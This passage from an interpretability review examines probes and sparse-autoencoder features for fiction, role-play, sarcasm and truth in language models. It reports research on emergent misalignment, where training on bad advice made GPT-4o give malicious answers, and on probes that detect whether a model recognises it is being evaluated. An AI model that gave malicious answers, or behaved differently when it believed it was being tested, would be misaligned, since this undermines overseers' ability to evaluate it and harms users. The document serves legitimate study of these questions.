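The later results also give little support to the idea that familiarity keeps the probe stable. The researchers estimated familiarity by the average probability that a model gave to the names and terms each statement is about, such as "Paris" or "asthma". For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, this was 0.248 for true city statements, 0.182 for fictional ones and 0.021 for synthetic ones. In medicine the figures were 0.385, 0.064 and 0.034. By this measure, fictional cities are nearly as familiar as real ones, while fictional drugs and diseases are almost as unfamiliar as synthetic ones. If familiarity kept the probe stable, fictional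 statements should have disrupted it least in the city domain, relative to synthetic ones, but they disrupted it most there. Three domains are too few to be conclusive, and the measure is rough because it depends on how predictable a name is in its sentence. For example, any one city is improbable after "The city of", however famous it is.

The size of the effect depends on the probe as well as the model. The main experiments used a probe that reads the activations at every token and leaves a wide margin between the two classes. With the subtraction method of Marks and Tegmark, relabelling noise caused retractions for 32% to 73% of true statements, depending on the domain, which Dies and colleagues regard as a weakness of that probe. With the subtraction probe, synthetic statements caused somewhat more retractions than fictional ones in every domain, for example 12.3% against 11.0% for words.

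The relabelling experiments train and test probes within one domain at a time, so they don't test whether a probe trained to recognise fictional cities also recognises fictional drugs. The truth probes did carry over from cities to other subjects, and a similar result here would strengthen the case for a general category of fiction. The fictional sentences also read like encyclopedia entries, which makes them more like the unicorn question about medieval writers than the request for a bedtime story. At most, then, the experiments show that a model distinguishes the subject matter of stories from other subject matter.

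### Stability of a single belief

The same laboratory has since changed its measure of stability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, no longer relabel whole groups. They ask how well each statement holds up beside the other statements that the model does not reject. A probe first sorts every statement as true, false or neither, and the researchers treat its verdict of "true" as a belief of the model. For a belief P, they build sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that the probe has not classed as false, and use a second probe to estimate how strongly the model still supports P. The score is

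stability of P = (number of statements x that leave P above the threshold) ÷ (number of statements x tried)

The threshold is the lowest support that any belief in that model and domain received on its own. A score of 1 means that no other statement lowers P below the threshold.

Across twelve chat models, the typical average stability score was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for words. Cities remain the most stable domain, but medicine is now the least stable, whereas in 2025 it was words. The strength of support for a statement on its own typically predicted less than half of the variation in its score, so stability is not the same as confidence. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

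Dies and colleagues also checked the score against behaviour. They paired beliefs that had equal support but different stability, and had a simulated user dispute the model's answer three times. The less stable beliefs shifted more, on average, in ten of the twelve models in each domain. But the differences were small, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero once the researchers allowed for chance. They also warn that the absolute scores depend on how they are estimated, and that a false belief can be very stable.

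The follow-up defines stability better, but its new datasets contain synthetic statements and no fictional ones. It therefore does not retest the claim that familiar fiction disturbs a model's representation of truth less than unfamiliar invention does. The later version of the first study is still the more relevant evidence for that question.

### Events that could and could not happen

Much fiction describes things that could not happen, so a model might also recognise it by its implausibility. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible because it would break a law of nature. The paper calls chilling it "using yesterday" inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense in any world.

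For each pair of categories, the researchers took matched pairs of sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking it inside a sigh. They recorded the activation at the final full stop of each sentence, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They called the resulting direction a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along this direction.

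The new pairs came from other datasets, and some were designed to mislead. "The laptop bought the teacher" uses the same words as the ordinary sentence "The teacher bought the laptop". Another pair compared "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", which makes no sense but uses related words, with a sentence in which a traveller funds the research, which is merely unusual. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on pairs of this second type. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors did as well as sentence probability on every distinction and sometimes far better. Results for smaller models were mixed.

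The distinctions appeared in a consistent order, both during training and from the early to the late layers of a network. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, then probable statements from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and last improbable from impossible, which young children also find difficult to tell apart.

Lepori and colleagues compared the vectors with human judgements, using earlier studies in which people had sorted the same events. They gave each sentence three numbers, its positions along three of the vectors, and fitted a simple statistical model that predicted from these what share of people would choose each category. They always tested it on a sentence left out of the fitting. Its predictions matched people's answers better than predictions from sentence probability did. Some examples for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, show the difference:

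| Someone is about to ... | Predicted "possible", from the vectors | Predicted "possible", from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The vectors also capture some of the disagreement among people about staying awake for five days. Comparisons with people's ratings suggest what the vectors represent. Positions along the probable–improbable vector followed ratings of how likely an event was, while positions along the impossible–inconceivable vector followed ratings of how easy a sentence was to picture.

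There is some evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes. Given the opening "Someone fed the child with a", a small Gemma model normally continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When Lepori and colleagues added the vector for impossible events, it continued with "new song", "video game" and "snake". The method is unreliable. For a sentence about measuring furniture, adding the same vector produced "laser" and "camera", which are odd at most. The researchers tested only two models and thirty openings, and call the evidence preliminary.

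The sentences behind these vectors are about equally rare in ordinary text, whatever their category, so a model cannot separate them just by how often it has seen them. Frequency could still explain the results for the fictional cities. But fictional events can be possible, as when Sherlock Holmes takes a cab or reads a newspaper. Impossibility is therefore another confound when looking for fiction in a model's activations, alongside unreal topics and unfamiliar names.

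### True in a story and true in the world

To handle fiction well, a model has to distinguish what is true in the Holmes stories from what is true in the world. Khatun and Brown (2024) ran an early behavioural test of this in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*. They gave 885 statements to nine models, including GPT-4. The statements included facts, misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and 83 came from fiction. With each statement, they asked "Is this true?", "Is this true in the real world?" or one of several variants, such as "I believe the following statement is false. Do you think I am right?"

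Khatun and Brown read the answers by hand and described trends instead of giving rates. No model was perfectly consistent, and only the answers from GPT-4 Turbo and zephyr-7b-alpha, a small open model, seemed to reflect a fairly stable view of the world. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user whichever side the user took. Contradictions were most common in answers about controversies and misconceptions.

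The test is flawed for the present purpose because Khatun and Brown expected the same answer to "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?". For a statement about Holmes, a careful speaker might answer yes to the first and no to the second, and a model that made this distinction would have looked inconsistent. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

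Their second experiment is more relevant here. They asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true, such as that unicorns exist. All the stories built on fictional statements followed the same plot, in which nobody believes in unicorns until somebody goes deep into the jungle and finds one. No model wrote about a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. Khatun and Brown took this as a sign that the models had no picture of the world that they could alter. It is equally possible that the models started from the real world, where there are no unicorns, and used the story to explain the exception. Or they may have reproduced a common plot.

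The later version of the study by Dies and colleagues includes a newer behavioural test on the same 21 models as the probe experiments. The researchers gave each model a list of up to 100 statements to treat as true, drawn from real facts and one of the other groups, and then checked which real facts it still accepted. This tests whether a premise about Bikini Bottom changes answers about Surat. Lists with synthetic statements caused more retractions than lists with fictional ones, and often the most of any group. The order was much the same with lists of 20 or 50 statements, and when the comparison was a list of real facts instead of no list. Familiar fiction therefore seems to disrupt answers less than unfamiliar invention does, a difference that the later probe results did not show. A model may keep known fiction apart from fact in its answers even where a linear probe finds no special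 stability for that fiction.

Dies and colleagues also separated fictional statements that are true in their own stories, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas", from ones that are false there, such as "Smallville is located in Virginia". When they retrained the probe counting only the first kind of fictional statement as true, retractions were nearly the same as when they counted all the fictional statements as true: 1.7% versus 2.1% for cities, 1.8% versus 1.7% for medicine and 4.0% versus 4.2% for words. These figures count lost verdicts on real facts, so they do not show whether the activations distinguish a Smallville in Kansas from one in Virginia, which a model would need to do to keep a story consistent.

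## Testing whether a probe reads the mode or only the topic

No published probe seems to have been trained to tell factual conversations from fictional ones. The closest evidence is a set of sparse autoencoder features that researchers found while studying other questions, such as how a model represents the character it is playing. Some of these features activate during role-play, stories or sarcasm. But stories also tend to have their own topics, style and wording, so a feature or probe may respond to any of these instead of the mode.

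### Features for role-play and stories

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) recorded features in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, in three settings. In the assistant setting, the model answered as itself. In the role-play setting, an instruction before the conversation told it to be a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In the story setting, the user asked for a story that mentioned an everyday concept. Most of the user's messages were identical in the assistant and role-play settings, so their topic can't explain a difference between those two.

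The researchers also tried to exclude features that responded only to wording. They changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as" in the role-play instruction, and replaced the request for a story with an opening for the model to continue. After they also filtered out rare and indiscriminate features, 108 of 11,755 features remained at the earliest of the three layers they studied.

Two of the 108 features stood out because they were active in role-play and stories but rarely in the assistant setting. Danilov and colleagues say these features mark a state they call "Immersive Simulation Mode", and they found a similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

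| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story on request | Story continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 100 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3 | 100 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 101460 | 0.0 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 85.8 |

Neither Gemma feature tracks fiction exactly. Feature 4360 is usually inactive when the user supplies an opening without asking for a story, so it seems to respond to the request for a story. Feature 133 is active in fewer than half of the teacher samples, although playing a teacher is as much a pretence as playing a janitor. The teacher's style is the closest of the characters' to the assistant's, which suggests that feature 133 responds to a manner of speaking. The Llama feature has neither gap, which makes it the best candidate so far for a signal of pretence.

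Steering also suggests that feature 133 affects style more than mode. *The Assistant in Disguise*, a post about the same study, gives an example in which the model played Lyra, an elven archivist in a fantasy library. Without steering, the reply opened with stage directions about her spectacles and velvet robe. When the researchers pushed feature 133 down, the reply began "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." The theatrical style was gone, but the model was still pretending to be an archivist. If the feature controlled the mode, we would expect the model to drop the pretence and describe itself as a language model. When the researchers pushed the feature up on a plain request for the model to introduce itself, it wrote literary prose about sunlight on a screen but still called itself an AI.

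A strong push in any direction can change a model's output, so Danilov and colleagues also steered along random directions. At the earliest layer, 36 of 50 random directions had some consistent effect. Pushing down the immersion features brought the assistant's voice back into a role-play or a story, but none of the random directions did, so this effect on style seems specific to those features.

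The assistant samples show that feature 133 can't be a detector of joking. It was active in about 6% of samples with a playful user, but in up to 23% with a stressed user and 16% with an angry one. In one of the playful samples where it was active, the user asked the model, as a "wise digital oracle", to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, and the model began its reply by adjusting its "digital spectacles".

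None of the three settings included a true story told vividly or an invented animal described in the flat style of an encyclopedia. In these data, fiction always came with an assigned character or a narrative, so the experiment can't separate fiction from those features.

Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* describes a broader direction, the one along which different characters vary most inside a model. Evaluators, consultants and analysts lie at one end, and ghosts, hermits, bohemians and leviathans at the other. The paper reports that steering models away from the assistant end makes them more likely to identify as something else. The axis does not just separate real beings from unreal ones, since hermits and bohemians exist. But it ranks characters by how much they resemble the assistant, so it may not register fiction that the model tells as the assistant, such as a bedtime story.

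### Features for sarcasm and humour

The most detailed evidence on sarcasm comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about only one, such as car maintenance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, identified the features whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers. Many of the ten concerned sarcasm or fiction.

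One feature responded to long passages of sarcastic advice, another to sarcasm in reported speech, and a third to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chat data, all three were most active when a user told the model to behave as a sarcastic assistant. Other features on the list responded to understatement in fictional narratives, conflict in fan fiction, a mixture of fiction and narration, and first-person prose. Wang and colleagues note that many of these features seem to represent properties of long stretches of text, and that the words activating them have no obvious connection to the concept. This makes the features less likely to be simple word detectors.

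Steering with the feature for reported sarcasm could make GPT-4o give factually wrong answers. The feature for sarcasm in fiction had the strongest influence on how often the model gave satirical or absurd answers. This feature was also more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Training on obviously wrong advice may lead a model to treat giving advice as a joke, but this explanation is tentative because the comparison used only one training run per dataset.

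The researchers chose these features for their link to malice, so the list does not cover humour in general and would probably leave out gentle jokes. They also did not test whether the fiction features stay inactive on true stories. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful training similarly amplified features for a mocking tone and for role-play in several models, but that study also started from harmful behaviour.

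Other researchers have studied humour as a trait of the model's own replies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for directions for a set of traits, including "humorous", at successive stages of training. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a grading model that gives a reply a high humour score if it has jokes, puns or a generally playful tone. A direction found this way could make replies funnier without showing how the model interprets the user's message. For example, a model could recognise "my unicorn had a flat tyre" as a joke and answer seriously, or miss the joke and answer with a pun.

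Irony bears more directly on stance, because an ironic speaker doesn't mean the words literally. The nearest probe study seems to be *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which trains linear probes to detect questions that aren't really requests for an answer. It treats sarcasm and irony as separate phenomena.

The labels on features are also uncertain. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with automatic descriptions, lists a feature from Llama-3.1-8B that one language model described as "pronouns" and another described as instructions for role-play, especially those that address the model as "you" or require it to write in the first person. Both labels fit because role-play instructions contain many pronouns, so more examples of this kind would not settle which is right. It would help to test the feature on role-play instructions without pronouns and on text that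 has pronouns but no role-play.

### The four-prompt test

The same approach can separate mode from topic if the prompts cover all four combinations of a real or unreal topic with a factual or fictional request. Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on factual questions about presidents and stories about unicorns. The table shows what the probe would output if it read only the topic and what it would output if it read only the mode.

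| Prompt | Used in training | Correct answer | Topic probe | Mode probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of the United States? | Yes | Factual | Factual | Factual |
| Write a story in which the president misses a train. | No | Fictional | Factual | Fictional |
| Where did medieval writers say unicorns live? | No | Factual | Fictional | Factual |
| Tell me a bedtime story about a unicorn. | Yes | Fictional | Fictional | Fictional |

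Both probes score 100% on the kinds of prompt used in training, including on new examples. On the other two kinds, the topic probe scores 0% and the mode probe scores 100%. The researcher should report accuracy on each of these two kinds separately, because a probe that always answered "fictional" would be right about the president story and wrong about the unicorn lore, scoring 50% overall.

A real activation may contain both topic and mode, in which case the result depends on which is stronger. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, and that an unreal topic adds 3 to the first while a request for fiction adds 1 to the second. The four prompts are then (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1), in the order of the table. A probe built by subtraction, as in the experiments of Marks and Tegmark on truth, has

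w = (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1)

and b = −5, which puts the boundary halfway between the two training prompts. The totals w·x + b are −5 for the president question, −4 for the president story, 4 for the unicorn lore and 5 for the unicorn story. A positive total means "fictional", so the probe is right about both training prompts and wrong about both new ones.

More generally, if the topic has strength s and the mode has strength m, the total is (m² − s²)/2 for the president story and (s² − m²)/2 for the unicorn lore. The probe gets both right if m is larger than s, and both wrong if s is larger. A probe can therefore fail the test even when the model represents the mode, as happens in this example. Training on all four kinds of prompt solves the problem, because the topic no longer predicts the label. A probe with w = (0, 4) and b = −2 then classifies all four correctly. The final test should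 use new topics, such as dragons and mayors, in case the probe has learned something specific to unicorns and presidents.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran a test with this structure on another property, whether a prompt comes from an evaluation of the model or from ordinary use. Evaluations usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary users write freely, so format is a confound here, as topic is for fiction. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with typical prompts of both kinds. She then tested it on conversational prompts that stood in for evaluation, and on ordinary requests that another language model had rewritten as test questions. For comparison, she trained a paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The next table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

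| Probe | Evaluation, test format | Evaluation, free format | Ordinary use, free format | Ordinary use, test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe behaves almost exactly like a pure format detector. Devbunova matched the lengths of its training prompts, so length can't explain this. Formal tone can't explain it either, because rewriting ordinary requests in academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect on the probe.

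The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts. The free-format evaluation prompts were all opening lines from one set of dialogues, which Devbunova herself describes as an approximation. The probe may have learned to recognise that set and the style of the rewritten requests, rather than the genuine signal that *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes it to have recovered. To rule this out for fiction, a researcher would need to test the probe on stories and questions from sources outside its training data.

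### When the probe reads style or format

Even with the topic held constant, fiction is easy to recognise by its vocabulary. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) separated fiction from non-fiction using only word categories, such as perception verbs and body-part nouns. F1 scores ranged from 0.886 to 0.998 across collections, with 0.964 for first-person fiction against memoirs. A probe on a language model's activations could match these scores by detecting the same kinds of words, so high accuracy alone would not show that it had found anything beyond vocabulary.

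Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a similar problem in research on reasoning. They tested the language model Qwen3-14B on three types of reasoning, with 250 tasks for each: deductive (drawing conclusions from rules), inductive (generalising from patterns) and abductive (choosing the best explanation). Each type came from a different dataset, which is standard practice. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type with 100% accuracy on held-out tasks.

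As a control, the researchers trained a probe to name the dataset. It also scored 100%, which was inevitable because each type had its own dataset. The abductive tasks offered two answers and the others four, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the abductive tasks. The probe still separated the remaining types almost perfectly, so it did not depend only on the number of options. The researchers also tried to predict the type from the number of options alone and reported 33.3% accuracy, no better than guessing. That figure is odd, because anyone who knew the number of options could identify all the abductive tasks and get 67% right overall by calling the rest deductive.

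In the main control, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the reply, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what was left scored about 33.5%, again close to guessing. They conclude that the original separation was "entirely format-driven".

The conclusion is too strong because all the deductive tasks came from one dataset, so subtracting that dataset's average activation also removes anything that deductive reasoning contributed. A model with three distinct ways of reasoning would have produced the same drop. Similarly, if every factual prompt were about presidents and every fictional prompt about unicorns, subtracting each topic's average would also remove the difference between the factual and fictional modes. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal. They suggest subtracting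 only the effects of length and the number of options, but leave this to future work.

To check how the model reasoned, the researchers also compared its written reasoning with a short description of each type and assigned it to the description with the most similar activations. This matched the intended type for 42.5% of tasks, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The model solved 86% of the tasks, so it seems to do well without reasoning very differently from one type to another. But the method may miss subtle differences because it depends on three descriptions that the researchers wrote.

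For the causal test, they took tasks that the model had got wrong and steered it from one type of reasoning towards another. It then solved 40.0% of them, against an average of 31.7% when they steered along 20 random directions of equal strength. Five of the random directions apparently did at least as well as the chosen one. Counting the chosen direction itself, this gives

p = (5 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) = 0.286

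which is far from statistical significance. The test used at most 15 tasks, however, so 40% is six tasks or fewer, and a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The study shows that a probe with perfect accuracy is not evidence that the model has distinct types of reasoning when the examples of each type come from a separate dataset, though the model may still have them. A probe for fiction would have the same flaw if its factual examples came from a quiz and its fictional examples from a collection of writing prompts. The four-prompt test avoids this flaw only if the researcher takes both kinds of request from the same sources and matches their length and layout.

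### Words about fiction and requests for fiction

The four prompts have another confound. Both fictional requests contain the word "story" and neither factual question does, so a probe that detected this word would pass the test. The car experiment from Viégas's lecture suggests a way to deal with this.

Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, present the problem as a choice between "a world model or a word model". Their probe for the user's social and economic status was 97% accurate on conversations that GPT-4 had written while playing different users, but that figure alone could not show whether the probe detected the user's status or only the user's choice of words. Comparing "I have a Rolls-Royce" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce" could separate the two explanations, because the price of the car affected the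 probe's reading only in the first case.

For conversational mode, the equivalent is to keep the word "story" and change whether the user is asking for one.

| What the user writes | Probe that reads "story" | Probe that reads the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me a story about a unicorn. | Fictional | Fictional |
| George told me his friend asked for a story about a unicorn. Is that a popular subject? | Fictional | Factual |
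| My daughter wants a story about a unicorn tonight. | Fictional | Probably fictional |
| Behind the school, a unicorn woke up hungry. Carry on. | Factual | Fictional |

The daughter's wish is similar to the father's Rolls-Royce in the original experiment. A rich father is some evidence that the user is rich too, and the predicted status rose with the price of his car. A daughter who wants a story is good evidence that the parent is asking for one. A probe that reads the mode should therefore respond to the daughter's wish more than to the friend's, though perhaps less than to a direct request.

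The last prompt asks for fiction without using the word "fiction". Danilov and colleagues ran this kind of test by giving the model an opening to continue. In that test, Gemma's feature 4360 mostly disappeared, while feature 133 stayed active.

Sparse autoencoder features need a similar check. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning by inserting a few words associated with each into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For a supposed fiction feature, the same test would put words like "dragon" and "whispered" into a tax form. If the feature became active, it would probably be responding to vocabulary.

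### A causal test of whether the model uses the mode

A probe that passed all these tests would show that the model represents the mode, but the model might still not use that representation. *Shared Imagination* (2024) found a similar gap in the behaviour of several models when it tested them on invented concepts. The models often recognised that a paragraph described an invented concept when asked whether the concept was real, but when they had to answer a multiple-choice question about such a paragraph, they were much less likely to choose the option stating that the concept did not exist.

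To test whether a model uses its representation of mode, a researcher could start with requests that allow either a factual or a fictional reply. Viégas's own example, a request to hear everything about unicorns, is one. "Tell me about a president who missed a train" is another. The next step is to take a mode direction that has passed the earlier tests and scale it to length 1. Calling this direction u, the model's reading on any prompt is u·x. The researcher then replaces the reading on the open request with the reading from a clear request for a story:

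new x = x + (u·x from the story request − u·x) u

This changes the activation only along u and keeps the reading within the range that ordinary prompts produce, avoiding the extreme pushes used in much steering research. If the clear request is for a unicorn story and the open request is about a president, an invented tale about a president would show that the direction affects the mode. If unicorns appear in the reply, the direction also carries topic. If the reply does not change, the model may not use the direction at that layer. Copying the reading from a factual question should make factual replies more common.

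The researcher should repeat the swap with random directions and with a direction for the topic. Twenty random directions, the number Sahoo and colleagues used, are barely enough, because p would be 1/21, or 0.048, even if none of them matched the mode direction's effect. With 99 directions, p could fall to 0.01. The topic direction should bring unicorns into the reply without making it more inventive. The researcher should also check unrelated behaviour, because a feature can have effects that nobody would guess from the text that activates it. For example, Anthropic found that features apparently related to gender bias could also change a model's age bias.

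The test should also cover different characters and different points in a conversation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which character the model is playing, so a mode direction found in ordinary chat might not work in role-play. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes conversations in which the readings for factual and non-factual answers swapped, so pushing the model's activations along a mode direction might also have the opposite effect later in a conversation.

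The swap shows only that the direction can affect the model's output. To test whether the model normally depends on the signal, the researcher also has to remove it from clear requests, for instance by setting u·x to the same middle value for every prompt. If the model does depend on it, some requests for a bedtime story about unicorns should then get a factual article about them, and some factual questions should get a story.

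If removing the signal changes nothing, the model may have other copies of it. In preliminary tests by Danilov and colleagues, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour connected with it. They suggest that several features can carry the same information, and that a model can recover it from other tokens. The researcher should therefore remove the signal at every token and in several layers, then train a new probe to check that the mode can no longer be read. If the new probe fails and the model still tells stories or answers questions as asked, its choice between the two does not depend on a linear representation of mode at those layers.

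## How representations of fact change over a conversation

A probe that works on single prompts may fail later in a conversation, because each new activation also depends on everything said before. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026). They trained a probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, then tracked its output on Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, over the course of role-plays, arguments and science-fiction stories. The probe measures whether an answer is factual, not whether the conversation is, but the study is one of the few to compare role-play with explicit fiction in the same model.

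### Reading both answers to a question

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. For example, "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" might become "Is sound unable to travel through the vacuum of space?" They removed unclear questions by hand. Because "yes" is correct as often as "no", a probe can't do well by treating every "yes" as true.

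There were two kinds of question. General questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", covered basic science and the model's identity, and should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), covered the conversation's subject, and the researchers expected the conversation to change the model's answers to them.

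The researchers added a question to the end of the conversation as if the user had asked it, and filled in "Yes" as if the model had replied. They recorded the activation at that one-word answer, then did the same with "No". This gave them an activation for each answer, including the one the model would not have chosen.

The probe was a logistic regression, the same kind of probe as in the earlier toy case. It computes a total φ = w·x + b, which is positive if the answer looks factual. The researchers trained it on 90% of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. They summarised its readings with a margin score:

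margin = sum over all questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

The score is positive when the probe rates correct answers as more factual than wrong ones, and negative when it does the opposite. The next table shows the calculation for two invented questions, before and after a conversation about chakras, which some Indian traditions describe as centres of spiritual energy in the body.

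| Question (correct answer) | When | φ(correct) | φ(wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does iron rust? (Yes) | Before | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Can a blocked chakra cause a fever? (No) | Before | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Does iron rust? (Yes) | After | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Can a blocked chakra cause a fever? (No) | After | −3 | 1 | −4 |

The margin falls from 10 before the conversation to 1 after it. It stays positive even though the chakra question has flipped, because the iron question's positive score is larger than the chakra question's negative one. Lampinen and colleagues avoided hiding such flips by scoring general and topic questions separately, which here would give 5 and −4 after the conversation.

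Subtracting one reading from the other also cancels b and any shift that affects both answers equally. This helped in one of the conversations, where the readings for correct and wrong answers both drifted towards "non-factual", because the margin shows only the change in their order.

### Opposite day

The first experiment used a short scripted game. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. The model agrees and gives two wrong answers as examples, that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun.

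After this script, the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it was playing along. With no prior conversation, the probe cleanly separated correct from wrong answers to questions it had not seen in training. The separation became much weaker after the user's announcement, and it reversed after the two examples, when the probe rated wrong answers as more factual than correct ones. A second probe, trained to separate ethical from unethical answers, reversed in the same way.

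Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe had never detected factuality itself. Chat training rewards correct answers, so in ordinary conversation the correct answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on ordinary conversation could track either property, but on opposite day the model is supposed to give an incorrect answer, which separates the two. Much milder changes to the prompt can also affect such a probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes trained on bare statements did not transfer consistently to prompts that asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct.

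The researchers fixed this by training on examples where the two properties disagree, which also works for topic and mode in the four-prompt test. They trained a new probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day script. In the half with the script, the expected answer is the wrong one, so a probe that detected only the expected answer would fail in training. They used the new probe for the remaining experiments on factuality.

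### Consciousness and chakras

The next two conversations involved role-play or came close to it. One was part of a published conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, which a language model wrote for the study, the chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The researchers replaced the chatbot's name with Gemma's in both conversations and presented the replies as if Gemma had written them.

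The table shows how often the model's own answers were correct in each setting, in per cent.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The probe's readings followed the same pattern. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions turned negative in both conversations. Opposite day changes the rule for every question, whereas the conversation about chakras changes what the model says about chakras but not what it says about the speed of sound. The drop in accuracy on identity questions to 63.3% may have the same cause, since the model had just called itself a god and its identity was therefore part of the topic.

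The consciousness result depends on treating a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer, which is open to dispute. The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

They also checked whether the flips came from their choice of method. The original probe, trained without opposite day, gave similar results. So did the refitted probe at other layers, from about a third of the way through the network, where factuality first becomes readable, to the end. Testing other layers matters because they had chosen the main layer partly for how well the probe handled general questions in these same conversations, which could have made its readings on those questions look steadier than they were.

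Finally, they tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for one that gives consistent readings across the two answers to a question. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly without a preceding conversation. After a conversation, these directions usually did no better than guessing on topic questions, and often did worse. Many also failed on general questions, so this method was less reliable than training with labels.

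### Live conversations, arguments and corrections

To test whether a replayed conversation affects a model differently from one it takes part in, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages as closely as its replies allowed. The readings for topic questions flipped in much the same way. Replaying a transcript with replies attributed to the model therefore seems to have a similar effect to the model writing those replies itself.

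In the next script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. If claims in the conversation had simply built up, the readings should have drifted gradually towards one side or settled in the middle. Lampinen and colleagues take the swings as a sign that the representation follows the model's current role and that the model's underlying knowledge has not changed. Whether a change in the representation counts as a change of belief is a separate question.

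A role can also end abruptly. The researchers added one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies. In the scripted answer, the model criticises its earlier replies. The readings for chakra questions then moved much of the way back towards the correct answers. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that criticising itself on one subject might make the model less confident on others, but they did not test this.

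### Stories presented as stories

In the last of the main experiments, the user asks for a story and the model tells one. The researchers generated two science-fiction stories with Google's Gemini 2.5 and edited them into this format. One is about a civilisation living inside the Sun. The other is about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. After each story, the researchers asked the model questions about the story's subject.

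The story about the Sun changed the readings very little. The story about the conscious model changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the role-play conversations did.

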